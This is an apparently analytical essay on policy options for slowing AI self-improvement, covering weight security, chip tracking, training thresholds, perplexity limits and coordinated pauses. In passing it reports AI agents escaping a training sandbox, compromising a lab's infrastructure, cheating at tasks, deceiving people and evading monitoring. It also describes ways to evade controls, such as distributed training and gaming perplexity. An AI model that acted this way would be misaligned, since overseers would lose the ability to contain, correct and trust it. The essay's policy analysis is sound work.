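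Stronger defences are another way to delay an AI that keeps improving, but the faster it improves, the shorter the delay. Suppose defenders improve their systems until only an AI eight times as capable as today's could break through. Reaching that level takes three doublings, which is three years if capability doubles annually but only six months if self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months.

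Some preparations could slow the improvement itself. A system that needs more computing power has to buy it, rent it or break into other people's machines. Patched servers and well-secured data centres make breaking in harder, and good logs help operators notice an intruder. Glasswing's repairs therefore help against a self-improving system as well as criminals, but they would not slow the improvement if the system's operator already owns enough chips.

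Human review would be a weak point for defenders. Open-source maintainers can't check AI-generated reports as fast as they arrive, and Anthropic has found that code review by its staff has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the code. The company tested an automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, which makes it a useful addition to human review but not a replacement. A fast-improving attacker could outpace defenders who keep a person in every step. The alternative is to trust AI systems to guard against other AI systems, which requires much of the same alignment progress that the delay was meant to allow.

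Alignment research is the preparation that most directly addresses the cause of the risk. Anthropic argues that the world should have the option of slowing AI development so that this research and social institutions can keep up. A reliable, published method for keeping an AI's successors under control would protect people from a careless developer who was willing to use it, but not from someone who wanted a system without limits. Serious software flaws in Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average, but there is no comparable figure for alignment because nobody has solved it yet, so nobody can say how long the research will take or how long a delay would need to be.

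Restrictions like Fable 5's classifiers can also delay alignment researchers outside the leading labs. These researchers are in the same position as the defenders in Commey's model, who wait longer than the adversaries. A developer could give them early access, as Anthropic did for software companies with Mythos Preview, but it would have to trust them with the same help on AI research that it was trying to keep from its competitors.

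## Limiting weights, data, chips and research

Several proposals try to control the ingredients of a self-improving system, either the weights of a capable model or the data, chips and research methods needed to train one. The most detailed come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers want governments to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until someone can build it safely.

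### Protecting the weights

Weight security is meant to undermine the access premise by preventing theft of the weights. A developer can let fewer employees read the weights, encrypt stored copies, and cap the amount of data that leaves the computers holding them.

A cap on outgoing network traffic slows the theft of model weights because the files are large. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open-weight models at around 1 TB. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying that much would take a little over two hours. If the developer's network let out only 10 GB of unexplained traffic a day, the same theft would take 100 days, which would give somebody time to notice it. The cap protects less if the thief can compress the weights first, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying them out on a portable drive.

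*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades such measures by how close the technology is to being usable. It rates weight security "medium", meaning that it still needs significant work. Models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes would limit the damage after a theft, but the paper rates both "low", meaning that they lack even working prototypes. Scher thinks a company's security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Weight security also does not apply to models that a developer publishes deliberately, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

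A developer that regretted training a model could delete it, but could not prove to others that it had. Training normally places copies of the weights on many chips and saves further copies along the way. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded all of these, someone could extract the weights through a side channel, for instance by measuring the hardware's power use. As Barnett points out, the developer could do this more easily than an outside thief, and it might want to keep a copy. Other governments would therefore have to monitor the developer indefinitely, and someone might already have moved a copy elsewhere before they started.

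### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer who expects outsiders to get a model can also leave dangerous material out of its training data to try to keep it from learning a particular ability. Unlike a classifier on a hosted model, this filtering still has some effect after people download the weights.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of the 90.5% it would have scored with the material. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by only about a sixth, though it doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

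The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot did not train K3.1 Pro from scratch. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably kept whatever the base had learned about hacking. Writing an attack is also largely programming, which the later training improved. A low score is also only weak evidence that a model is safe. Kimi K3 scored 33% but completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, Forkast reports. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can also train it on the material that Moonshot left out.

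To contain self-improvement this way, a developer would have to remove a model's skill at AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit programming text to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such a limit would probably also remove much of the model's programming ability, and therefore much of its value to customers. More selective methods include filtering out only the material about AI research, and "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a skill. Scher thinks both might help but that neither is robust. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model is able to do, so a low test score doesn't prove that the skill is gone.

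AI research probably overlaps with programming even more than hacking does. Agents at the leading labs mostly contribute engineering, and a model that can write and repair the code for a weather simulation can do much the same for a language model. If the model lacks some knowledge, a user can give it published papers to read through the harness. Developers are therefore unlikely to be able to remove a model's research skill with current methods while keeping its coding skill.

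### Limiting the size of training runs

Barnett's plan would let governments stop the training of more capable models by controlling the chips. It builds on the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which the United States and China would lead. The treaty supplies most of the numbers in these steps:

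1. Governments set a training threshold, counted in arithmetic operations. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs alone.
2. Owners move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. The treaty forbids clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
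3. Inspectors check what the chips in those centres are doing, mainly whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Devices built into the chips could later take over some of this work.
4. Officials track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so this is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.
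5. Governments restrict research that would defeat the threshold, and each country lets the others verify that it is keeping to all of these rules.

At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a cluster of 16 would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and nearly five years to reach 10^24, the upper threshold. That threshold is about a quarter of the 4 × 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues estimate it took to train DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using that model but could not train another on the same scale. The treaty sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

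If the plan worked, it would make the access premise false even for developers who would never restrict themselves. It would also weaken the premise of unconstrained use, because anyone with enough chips to train a powerful model would have to work under inspection.

Developers could get around the threshold by training one model across many small clusters. Sixty permitted clusters could reach 10^24 operations in a month if they lost no time exchanging data. Real clusters would lose a good deal of time, but researchers keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, permitting only smaller ones, or having internet providers look for suspicious transfers. Better algorithms would also weaken the threshold, but more slowly. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a permitted cluster could take about ten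 weeks to train a model as capable as one that requires 10^24 operations today.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a blunter plan, a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could verify it from satellite images and electricity use, because a chip factory is large and hard to hide. The moratorium would not cover chips that already exist.

#### Why running a model is harder to restrain

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 16 chips the treaty leaves unmonitored can hold 1.28 TB, enough for a 1 TB model. A larger model, such as Kimi K3 at 1.4 TB, would need more chips or compression. To stop people from running a dangerous model, governments would therefore have to find and monitor clusters that fit in one room, whereas limiting training only requires them to watch large data centres.

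The difference matters most for models that can do AI research. Such a model could look for better algorithms just by running, without any training run large enough to cross the threshold. For this reason, Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains one. Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help to build a system that would, or could become either after modification. By this definition, the threshold might come too late, because a model can help substantially without working alone, and the labs' unreleased models may already be giving that kind of help.

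#### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make a later restraint harder or impossible, and judges how easily people could reverse each of them.

| What goes wrong with | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Developers find ways to fool the monitoring |
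| The training threshold | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need far less training | Training across scattered clusters becomes practical; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate and copy itself without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts or war breaks out between states | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement aren't credible |

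All five entries in the "almost impossible" column involve knowledge or software, which nobody can take back once people have copied it. Other failures are easier to reverse, since governments might still find hidden chips with enough effort and leaders can change their minds. But a reversible failure can cause an irreversible one. If states refuse inspections for five years and then relent, somebody may have trained a dangerous model in the meantime.

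Barnett sees no way to tell when such a point of no return is near, and concludes that governments should start tracking chips and building monitoring tools now. This recommendation is easier to accept than the treaty itself, because a government can track chips without having decided to stop anything.

### Chip tracking in law and practice

The United States is close to requiring some chip tracking, though for a different purpose. Its export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a shell company legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in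 three months.

The leading technical proposal measures how quickly a chip replies to a signal. A server at a known location sends the signal, and the chip returns a message that cryptographically proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away and can't be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because network congestion also causes delays. An unplugged chip doesn't reply at all. Transformer cites an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

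CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, judges this method feasible, though at a nontrivial cost. The method would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks the debate has paid too little attention to its weaknesses. The report recommends that a certified third party run the servers and that inspectors follow up suspicious results in person.

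Chip companies have been less willing to call tracking feasible, at least in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the proposal, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. There is no written record of this, and Nvidia did not comment. But the company already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and this tool could show what country a chip is in.

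A House committee approved the proposal, the Chip Security Act, on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The text that lawmakers then put forward includes language from all three, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), but the Act had not become law as of early December 2026. In practice, tracking has been more improvised. Reason's *Trump's Tracking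 of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments.

Even if the act becomes law, it would provide only a small part of what Barnett's plan needs. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. It would not cover most of the world's AI chips, which are in American data centres. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism and could choose among several, including periodic audits. Rehman objects that audits must be unannounced, or owners can move the chips before the auditors arrive. The act would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Such a record would be valuable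 to anyone verifying a later treaty.

Tracking a chip's location doesn't show how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server may be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Barnett's plan addresses this by having inspectors examine how people use the chips. Barnett and colleagues rated readiness in 2025 as "low" for both on-chip location tracking and on-chip monitoring, and "high" for ordinary inspections of data centres.

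Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", citing better algorithms and a fast-growing grey market in chips. The grey market exists largely because China wants chips that the United States is trying to keep from it. A treaty that included China would remove much of that demand, although a secret project would still buy chips. Better algorithms could get around limits on chips whether or not China joined, which is why the treaty also restricts research.

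### Restricting research and checking that people comply

Limits on research are mainly aimed at the timing premise. If methods stopped improving, the number of chips needed for a dangerous system would stop falling, and a limit on chips could last for decades. But a government can't count ideas the way it counts chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying such limits, but doesn't settle what research to ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five target the use of declared chips, and three try to prevent the development or spread of research tools and knowledge.

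Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project with its own data centre, an established AI company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic or small group.

Whistleblowers are among the best hopes for exposing a state project. Scher proposes rewarding them through a scheme modelled on a US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher in a secret government laboratory risks much more than a banker does, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to the informant's family. Other countries would have to fund the rewards, because a government is unlikely to fine itself for its own project.

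For established companies, Scher proposes automated code review. An AI would read all of a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, such as a program containing a new training algorithm, so inspectors would not need to see the company's other secrets. But they would need proof that the company had submitted all its code, and they would have to trust the reviewing AI, which might be open to manipulation or might try to sabotage the check.

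Checking training runs could catch a state project or a small group when it needs more computing power. Either could develop a method in secret on a few chips, but might have to rent time in a monitored data centre to use it at scale. Inspectors there would review the training code for methods that nobody had published before the ban. These checks fail if the violator owns a large enough secret data centre.

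The fourth method, monitoring what people publish, is suited to catching rogue academics, some of whom would break the rules on principle and want others to know about their results. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. A group that published nothing would escape this check, though investigators might still catch it with a sting operation, such as posing as someone with chips to rent.

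#### Small experiments and copied researchers

All of these methods have trouble limiting small experiments. As described earlier, about half the innovations behind two major models needed fewer than eight H100s, and the treaty leaves a cluster of 16 unmonitored. Someone could therefore do much of the banned research on legal hardware that no inspector visits.

Scher expects that making the research a crime would itself stop most of it. Investors would leave, most scientists would stop, and total effort might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, an estimate Scher calls speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's worth of progress would then take between 10 and 100 years.

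This calculation depends on people doing the research. At present, a secret project has to recruit from the small group of people with the right skills, and other governments can notice if those people disappear from public work. An AI that could do the same research would remove this constraint, because anyone with its weights and enough chips could run copies of it instead of recruiting. The threat of prison would not deter the copies, and the project might employ hardly anyone who could inform on it.

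Few people object on privacy grounds to monitoring AI systems that do research. A data centre can run classifiers on everything a model reads and writes, whereas similar surveillance of a person would be illegal in many countries. But this works only on monitored chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if an agreement comes after AI can do the research. The catalogue therefore includes preventing the development of such systems and, failing that, keeping their weights from spreading. Both depend on securing weights and removing skills from models, and current methods for doing so are weak.

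### Surveillance, cost and refusal

These proposals would give governments a lot of power over researchers. Scher's catalogue of methods includes monitoring software on work computers, regular interviews and even lie detectors, which Scher acknowledges are unreliable. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated checks could offer partial protection by keeping most information from human inspectors, and some methods, such as whistleblower channels, intrude very little. Scher and colleagues add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents will not reassure people who think the government's existing powers are too broad.

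The treaty would also concentrate control over AI in a council led by two governments. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. This reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon and thinks its owners could control it. Anyone who doubts either would be accepting a sure increase in state power to prevent a concentration of private power that might never happen.

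It is hard to estimate how much useful research the limits would block, because nobody has defined exactly which research they would cover. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of more capable AI, end the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But a better way to train a specialised system may also work for a language model, so inspectors would have to decide whether to allow it, and cautious inspectors would ban too much. Barnett wants to limit only research that makes AI more capable in general, but that includes a good part of the field.

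States may refuse to accept limits. China's government denounced the American chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Transformer reports that China's authorities have also questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls. A tracking requirement might push buyers towards Chinese chips that no American agency could monitor. The bills are aimed at China, so its opposition to them doesn't show how it would respond to a treaty that bound both sides. But if they passed, the first large-scale use of chip tracking would be against China, in the same rivalry that a treaty would have to overcome.

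Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other's inspectors despite deep distrust. For states that stay outside an agreement, Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions, with sabotage or force as a possible last resort, but concede that no government yet has the political will for any of this. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent, because no member has ever used its right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice. Inspecting military data centres would be harder still, because rivals could not tell whether a state that kept inspectors out was hiding an AI project or only its ordinary secrets.

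## Capability limits, disclosure and agreements to slow down

Some proposals would limit how capable a model developers may build, what they may keep secret, or how fast they may develop AI. Unlike restrictions on customers, such rules could cover the models that labs use internally, which do the most to speed up AI research. But somebody has to decide which uses of AI in AI development need special rules.

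### Where to draw the line

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Jackson leads the Institute for Security and Technology's programme on this subject, which began with an $875,000 grant. Looking at configurations as well as models makes sense because the same model can be a programming assistant in one setup and drive a self-improvement loop in another. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, ran on an ordinary commercial model.

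*当AI开始自己造自己* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article, proposes five levels based on how much of the improvement loop the AI carries out. It objects that the plans OpenAI and Anthropic had put forward by July address only a model's capabilities and catastrophic risks, not the loop.

| Level | What the AI does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary development | Nothing extra |
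| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and permissions, and outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and joint international evaluation of every experiment |

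The boundaries between levels are not sharp. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed goal, a higher test score, but it also diagnosed its own weaknesses and rewrote its own code. If it belongs on the third level, everyone who downloads it would need an outside tester, a rule no government could enforce on people's own computers. Anthropic was probably below the fourth level in August 2026, but Claude's share of the company's research had risen so fast over the previous six months that a lab could reach that level between two annual audits.

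The article also recommends that no system both propose a change and judge whether it worked, and that a person approve every major change. Labs would have to change some practices. For example, Claude models graded how much of Anthropic's research Claude had led.

Developers can take some precautions without agreeing on where self-improvement begins. In 2025, a group of researchers proposed four minimum safeguards for labs whose agents do much of their AI research:

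- understanding the safety-critical details of how the lab trains and tests its models, even when AI does the work
- detecting agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs
- quickly telling the home government about catastrophic risks that emerge
- securing critical software against theft

The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 show why a lab needs to monitor its own systems. But these safeguards, like the five levels, affect only developers who adopt them or whose governments require them.

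### Measuring a model by how well it predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure such limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

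The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

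Suppose a passage has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training.

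Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques in AI development mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts, also works no matter how much of the development AI carried out. Because a lab can calculate it before anyone uses the model, a limit on perplexity could cover models that the lab never releases.

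Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example is a successor to reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, a current practice that Pachocki expects to become less reliable. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2 on its test data.

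Models are improving quickly on this measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one, so labs that want to agree on a limit before reaching it may have little time.

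#### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

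OpenAI's older models show how much this matters. The table uses figures reported in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), and the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, the less capable of the two. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

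Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A model trained this way learns whatever earns a reward, which can include cheating. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Labs could also find better training methods while the limit was in place, so models might improve suddenly once it was lifted.

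In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Across 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%, so a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. The pace might fall by less than half, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

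A lab could also manipulate its score to make its model look less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. A real lab would need a subtler method. This limit would reverse developers' usual incentive, which is to make their models look better on benchmarks.

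Comparing labs is difficult even if they are all honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers perplexity per token. Suppose two models give a word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity per token is 1.39. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its log-perplexity per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, but labs would also need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

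These problems weaken the proposal but don't make it useless. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version in which labs stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They judged it good, but less good than other ways to slow development, and thought it could be part of a better system. Pachocki had already listed several of the weaknesses, including advances outside pretraining. Kaplan likewise wants a combination of measures.

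More basically, OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the statement a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far, although a fixed number tied to a fixed milestone would be a real limit.

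It would still bind only the labs that accepted it. Anyone can measure the perplexity of an open-weight model, as Ivanov did, but only after its developer has published it. To measure a closed model's perplexity, outsiders would need the lab's cooperation or an inspector.

### Telling governments and auditors

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. According to the Center for AI Safety, the order divided the testing among several national security organisations, including the NSA, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, although its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appeared in July.

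The order applies before a general release, so it does not cover a model that a lab keeps for itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2. If a lab uses a new model internally for four months and then sells it, the government may not see it until the fourth month. By then the model may have helped build its successor.

Few other rules cover internal use. One that does is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, which requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the EU market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

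The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would require independent audits of frontier developers. It would also override local laws on AI development but preserve those on deployment. If it overrode California's law, the value of the change would depend on whether the federal auditors could examine internal models.

Mandatory audits could improve on the current arrangement, in which companies choose what outsiders may publish. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment of its research and that METR has close ties to the industry. An auditor with legal powers could show a regulator the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from that assessment and publish a shorter version for the public. Lorica suggests tracking two things in 2027, AI's share of model development and any improvement in people's ability to monitor these systems. A lab could report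 both without revealing how it trains its models.

Disclosure can conflict with preventing diffusion, since a detailed report on how AI speeds up research might help a competitor do the same. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in publishing its perplexity figures, which give rivals a clearer picture of its progress. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures mattered more than that risk.

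Unlike a voluntary limit, a disclosure law applies to every developer under a government's authority, including those that disagree with it. It doesn't reach secret projects or foreign labs that stay out of the country's market. The reports also don't slow development unless someone acts on them.

### Sharing internal models with rivals

Under a proposal called internal model transparency, a lab that starts using a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at other labs. This is meant to make self-improvement less profitable. A lab that builds a better AI researcher can currently use it to pull ahead in every other field, so its rivals feel they must build one too. The advantage seems real, since Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 after OpenAI staff used its coding tool ahead of GPT-5's launch.

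In an invented example, a better research model costs $2 billion to build and would earn $1 billion from customers. If the lab could keep the model private, it would earn another $3 billion by getting ahead of its rivals, for a profit of $2 billion. If it had to share the model, it would lose $1 billion, so it wouldn't build it. But if customers would pay $3 billion, the lab would build the model under either rule. Coding models already bring in a great deal of revenue, so a sharing rule would remove only one of the reasons to build them.

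The proposal resembles Howard's, except that the leading lab could keep using its own model. In the earlier two-lab example, sharing lets the runner-up finish after 8 months instead of 10.7, while the leader still finishes after 6. Sharing therefore slows the frontier only if labs respond by investing less in AI that does research. If they don't, it speeds up the followers and leaves more labs near the frontier, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

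The rule would also let outsiders test models that only their developers can examine now. For example, safety teams at other labs might have noticed the danger in the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face intrusion before it happened. This is a good reason to open internal models to outside testers, but the testers don't have to be competitors. An independent evaluator could test a model without using it to build anything.

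A regulator would mainly have to check that a lab offers rivals the same model its own staff use, at a reasonable price. That is simpler than monitoring every data centre, though a lab could secretly weaken the version it shares. A US law could compel every American lab to take part, but Chinese labs could keep their models private unless their government joined. Sharing would also spread the most capable models to more companies, giving thieves more places to try to break in.

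### Pausing together

Noahpinion calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over slowing development. More than a thousand employees of leading labs have signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter arguing that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone and that nobody yet has the tools to slow development across the whole frontier.

Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. An agreement would also need to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

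A lab can pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less than a coordinated pause, because another company would take the lead and the world would be no closer to deciding together what to do. Evidence on how fast capabilities spread supports part of this view. If one lab stops for a year while its closest rival is three months behind, the rival takes the lead after about three months. If all the leading labs stop for a year, developers of open-weight models who are six to nine months behind could still catch up in that time, though they might slow down without a leader to learn from.

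A lab that pauses alone can still prevent harm from its own systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a lab may stop alone despite competition, at least after a specific incident.

#### What verification would have to show

Anthropic distinguishes between detecting a violation, such as a secret training run, and verifying compliance, which is harder. Finding no secret run verifies compliance only if any that existed would very probably have been discovered. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding a secret run each month, a violator would still have a 26% chance of staying hidden for six months.

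Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the equipment they require has many legitimate uses. A pause would also have to cover how labs use existing models. Otherwise a lab could keep thousands of agents looking for better algorithms and apply the results as soon as the pause ended.

The more a lab gains by cheating, the more reliable the checks must be. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse a party's decision whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. The table illustrates the problem with invented payoffs for lab A, and lab B's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

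| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Lab A continues | 4 | 1 |

Without any checks, lab A does better by continuing, whatever lab B does. Lab B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing. Now suppose that both agree to pause, and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d. When they do, the other lab resumes work and the cheat gets only 1. A lab that cheats can then expect:

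4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

Suppose that keeping to an agreement to slow down is worth 3 to a developer, cheating undetected is worth 4, and getting caught is worth 1. Cheating is then worth less than complying, on average, if inspections catch more than one third of cheaters, so even mediocre inspections would be enough. But if a secret lead is worth 20 instead of 4, inspections have to catch more than about 89%. Anthropic calls the incentive to cheat "enormous", because whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead.

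If the labs believe that self-improving AI is likely to escape their control, however, continuing alone might be worth only 2. Neither lab would then want to cheat on a pause, and each would need only some assurance that the other will stop. Disagreements about a pause are therefore partly disagreements about the value of winning. Conitzer argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement is likely to turn out, so labs may not know which game they are playing.

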